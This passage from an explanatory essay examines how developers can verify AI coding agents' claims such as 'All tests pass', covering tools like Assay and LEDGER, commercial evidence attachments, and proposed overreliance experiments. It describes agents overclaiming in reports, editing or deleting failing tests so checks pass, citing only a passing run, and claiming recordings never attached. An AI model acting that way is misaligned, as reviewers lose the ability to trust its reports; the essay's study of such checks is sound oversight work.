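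The accuracy result is inconclusive. If HANSEL really raises the success rate from 17 in 28 to 19 in 28 when the agent's answer is wrong, a study would need about 700 independent judgments per display to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The measure also counts participants as incorrect whether they accepted a wrong answer or rejected it but couldn't find the right one in time, so the table doesn't show how much people overrelied on the agent.

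Confidence rose by more than a point, a clearer increase than in the check-mark study. The researchers don't report confidence separately for mistakes, so it is unknown whether people who were wrong also felt surer. Some participants mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected steps, much like the people in the check-mark studies who trusted a process that looked reasonable.

HANSEL also changed where people looked. Among correctly completed tasks, participants with the ordinary display went straight to a browser and redid the task themselves in 10 of 42 cases. With HANSEL, nobody started that way, and in 23 of 46 cases participants never left the interface. This probably explains much of the time saved. But someone who reads only HANSEL's selection can't find a page it missed, as they might by redoing the search.

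Participants opened the evidence in all 56 HANSEL tasks, but they knew the researchers were watching and had asked for correct answers. The study therefore shows that HANSEL makes checking faster, which lowers c in the checking rule, but it doesn't show that HANSEL gets people to check. If a similar display cut the four-minute login check by the same 22%, the check would take 3.1 minutes, and the error rate above which it is worthwhile would fall from 6.7% to about 5.2%. A developer who thinks the risk is 6% should then check, but one who thinks it is only 5% because of the check marks still would not.

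### Three versions of "All tests pass"

For code, the evidence is mostly in the action log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking a claim about an action to the tool call that performed it, and a claim about an outcome to the action that verified it. If the log has no test run, the interface could mark "All tests pass" as unsupported.

Of the 20,641 claims extracted from real reports, 62.7% were action claims and 32.0% were outcome claims. The remaining 5.3% were mostly statements such as "I did not modify the config." No single log entry can support a claim like that, so software has to search the whole log for changes to the file.

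In the login example, software could replace the agent's "All tests pass" with one of these messages (the numbers are invented):

| What the log shows | What the developer reads |
| --- | --- |
| A test run after the last edit | "49 of 49 tests passed after the last edit. The new capital-letter test failed on the old code and passes now. *Open output*" |
| No test run | "The agent reports that all tests pass. No test run found in the log, only three text searches of the test files. *Run tests*" |
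| A test run that includes tests the agent changed | "49 of 49 tests passed, but the agent edited 2 of them. With the original versions of those 2, 47 of 49 pass. *Show edits*" |

The software around the agent has to write these messages, since a model that overclaims in its report could also overclaim in them. The wording "No test run found in the log" is safer than "the tests did not run", because a recorder can miss an action. An edited test isn't proof of cheating. The old test may have required the site to reject capital letters, in which case the agent was right to change it. The developer can check by reading the two edits identified in the message, which takes a minute.

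The phrase "after the last edit" matters because a passing result goes out of date when the code changes. *Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) describes a tool that tracks this. It stores each test claim with the command, its exit code, the number of tests and a fingerprint of the output. It also fingerprints the code under test and everything it depends on. The login result would become stale if someone later changed how the site reads email addresses, but not if they changed an unrelated page. In the paper's trials on five public software projects, fingerprinting each part of the code without its dependencies missed 23% to 68% of the claims that needed rechecking.

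Assay also blocks a merge if fewer tests ran than before, unless a person has approved the change. This rule would catch an agent that deleted a failing test, but not one that rewrote the test to pass, since the count would stay the same. Assay blocked all nine kinds of cheating that Tiwari and colleagues scripted. They did not test it with working agents or ask whether developers make better decisions with it.

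The same approach works for files other than code. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant whose software logs every action in an append-only record, along with fingerprints of the files it read and wrote. The workspace labels each file "current", "stale" or "unverified", so unlike a tick, the label can show that a file's status is unknown.

### How LEDGER connects a claim to its evidence

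A long session contains hundreds of log entries, and a person or a program has to decide which ones support which claim. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that does this for OpenAI's Codex. The system runs beside the agent and doesn't depend on the agent to report its own work.

LEDGER records events such as the user's prompt, each tool call and its result, and the end of the session. It also keeps an unaltered copy of the session transcript, because the event recorder may miss some tools. Ordinary software turns this material into a list of records. A language model then groups the records into pieces of work and phases of the task, and draws labeled links between them, such as a change "checked by" a test or a result that "supports" a claim. A reviewer can start at the final claim, follow the links back to the test, and open its recorded output.

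In one of the paper's two case studies, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks. The function finds a shortest path that visits given points in order. The agent's final status mentioned one passing test run, but the graph showed two stages. The agent first tested whether the path visited the points in order. It then looked at how similar functions handle missing points, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. A reviewer could see in the graph which test covered which behavior, something neither the final status nor the finished code showed.

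The links are less reliable than the records. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the model's groupings and links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, and they call the graph an aid to review, not a source of truth. The risk is considerable, since a model as lenient as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's automated judge could draw a "supports" link from a text search to the claim "All tests pass". Kim and colleagues suggest that future versions visually distinguish recorded from inferred structure and draw attention to unsupported claims.

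An accurate link can also fail to show that the work is done. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on tracing agents' evidence, separates five conditions that current systems often fail to distinguish: whether a citation exists, whether its source is relevant, whether the source supports the claim, whether it contradicts the claim, and whether evidence is missing. A link from "All tests pass" to a test log meets the first two conditions even if the log records a failure. If the agent ran the tests twice and linked only to the log of the run that passed, that log supports the claim but leaves out the failed run.

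Kim and colleagues demonstrate LEDGER on two sessions they ran themselves and report no user study. Nobody has shown that people who see its graph check more or catch more errors than people who read the ordinary log.

### What current products attach to finished work

Commercial coding agents already attach evidence to their work, but they differ in who chooses it. OpenAI (2025) trained the original Codex model to cite logs. The software records the output, but the model selects which parts to cite.

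GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announces a permanent link from each of the agent's commits (saved sets of changes) to the full logs of the session that produced it. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, those logs contain the agent's reasoning as well as its tool use, so readers still have to separate commentary from actions. The agent's commits also carry a "Verified" label. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) says the label means that the commit came from the agent and nobody has tampered with it. Like the padlock, the label accurately shows where something came from, but a hurried reviewer could take it to mean that somebody has checked the code.

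Several products record the agent trying out its own work. Devin, an agent from Cognition, can open the finished program in a browser, follow a short test plan and send the user a video. The video slows down at key moments, where Devin adds text labels such as "Feature confirmed working". According to Cognition's documentation, the video is meant to make a reviewer think "yep, it works" and merge the change. Cognition describes it as a quick check of one main path and recommends existing tests for anything more thorough.

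For the login bug, a video of someone typing a capital letter and reaching the right account would be good evidence. It would arguably be better than a unit test because it shows the whole site working, but it would not show whether resetting a password still works. The label "Feature confirmed working" only adds the agent's opinion of the footage.

Cursor attaches screenshots, videos and log references, and lets the user take over the agent's remote desktop to try the program. Nelle and Robbins describe several examples from inside the company in *Cursor agents can now control their own computers*. In one, the agent changed a label that reports code problems, then recorded itself testing a file with errors and a file without any. Testing both was a good choice, because a label that always read "No linter errors" would have passed a test of the clean file alone.

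In another example, the agent had to test a page that was still hidden behind a setting, so it bypassed the setting, recorded the test, and restored the setting before submitting the code. This was a sensible way to test the page, but the video showed a slightly different program from the one the reviewer received.

When Google (2025) introduced its Antigravity coding platform, it advised users to verify "with Artifacts, not logs." The artifacts include task lists, plans, screenshots and browser recordings, which Google says let users verify the agent's logic "at a glance". According to Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE*, the agent also produces a walkthrough after coding that explains what it did. Raw logs are tedious, as Google says, but grouping all of these as artifacts hides a difference that matters for checking, because a screenshot comes from the running program while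 the agent writes the task list and the walkthrough. In the desktop version of Anthropic's Claude Code, the agent tests a web page by clicking through it and taking screenshots, and the user can operate the same running page.

| What the user receives | What software captures | What the agent chooses or writes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full action log | Every recorded tool call and result | Which actions to take |
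| Cited test output | The output | Which tests to run and which output to cite |
| Screenshot or recording | What was on the screen | What to try, when to record, any labels |
| Task list or walkthrough | Nothing about the work itself | All of it |
| Running program the user can try | The program's actual behavior | The code and how the demonstration is set up |

Attachments can fail too. In a Cursor forum thread, *Cursor cloud agents do not post their screenshots or videos to PR*, a user describes agents that said they had recorded a video or taken a screenshot but never included it, and others that gave broken links. This is one user's account and gives no failure rate. Software can prevent the problem by creating the link only after confirming that the file exists.

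None of these companies' pages reports an experiment on whether the attachments lead users to check more or accept fewer wrong results. The companies cite speed and convenience as the benefits. Both help a busy reviewer, but a video can also speed up a mistaken approval.

### Evidence that nobody opens

Reference links in AI search seemed to reassure people who never clicked them. If links to test output have the same effect on developers, attaching evidence could lead them to skip checks they would otherwise have made.

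Better evidence could then leave about as many errors in the code. Suppose that without a link to the evidence, half of developers test the login by hand and each test catches half of the wrong fixes, so 25% are caught overall. With a link, anyone who opens it catches 80% of the wrong fixes, but only 30% of developers open it, and the rest feel reassured and skip the manual test. Overall, 24% are caught.

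Designers can reduce this risk by putting the most important fact in the message itself. A developer who reads "No test run found in the log" or "the agent edited 2 of them" learns of the problem without opening anything. This only works for problems that software can recognize, so a developer would still have to open the output to notice that the tests cover the wrong behavior. The HANSEL paper suggests marking uncertain steps, or asking users to inspect a specific piece of evidence before accepting an answer.

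An experiment could measure the reassurance by giving three groups of developers the same mix of right and wrong fixes with different messages. The first group would see only "All tests pass". The second would see it with a working link to the test output. The third would see it with a note that the test output exists but that they can open it only after deciding whether to accept the fix. The third group couldn't learn anything from the output before deciding, so if they accepted more wrong fixes than the first group, the mention of evidence would be the cause. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the link does more good than harm.

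The main analysis would have to include everyone in each group, not just those who opened the link, who may have been more careful from the start. The researchers would count the wrong fixes people accepted and the right ones they rejected, and record their time spent, confidence and any other checks they made. Some of the wrong fixes should have test output that reveals the error, and others should have output that looks clean, because opening the evidence helps only with the first kind.

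Companies could also use their own products to record how often reviewers play a video or open a log before merging, and how often the merged code later needs repair. Reviewers probably open more evidence for changes that already worry them, so simply comparing repair rates could make opening the evidence look harmful. Showing the link to the evidence on a random half of changes would avoid that problem.
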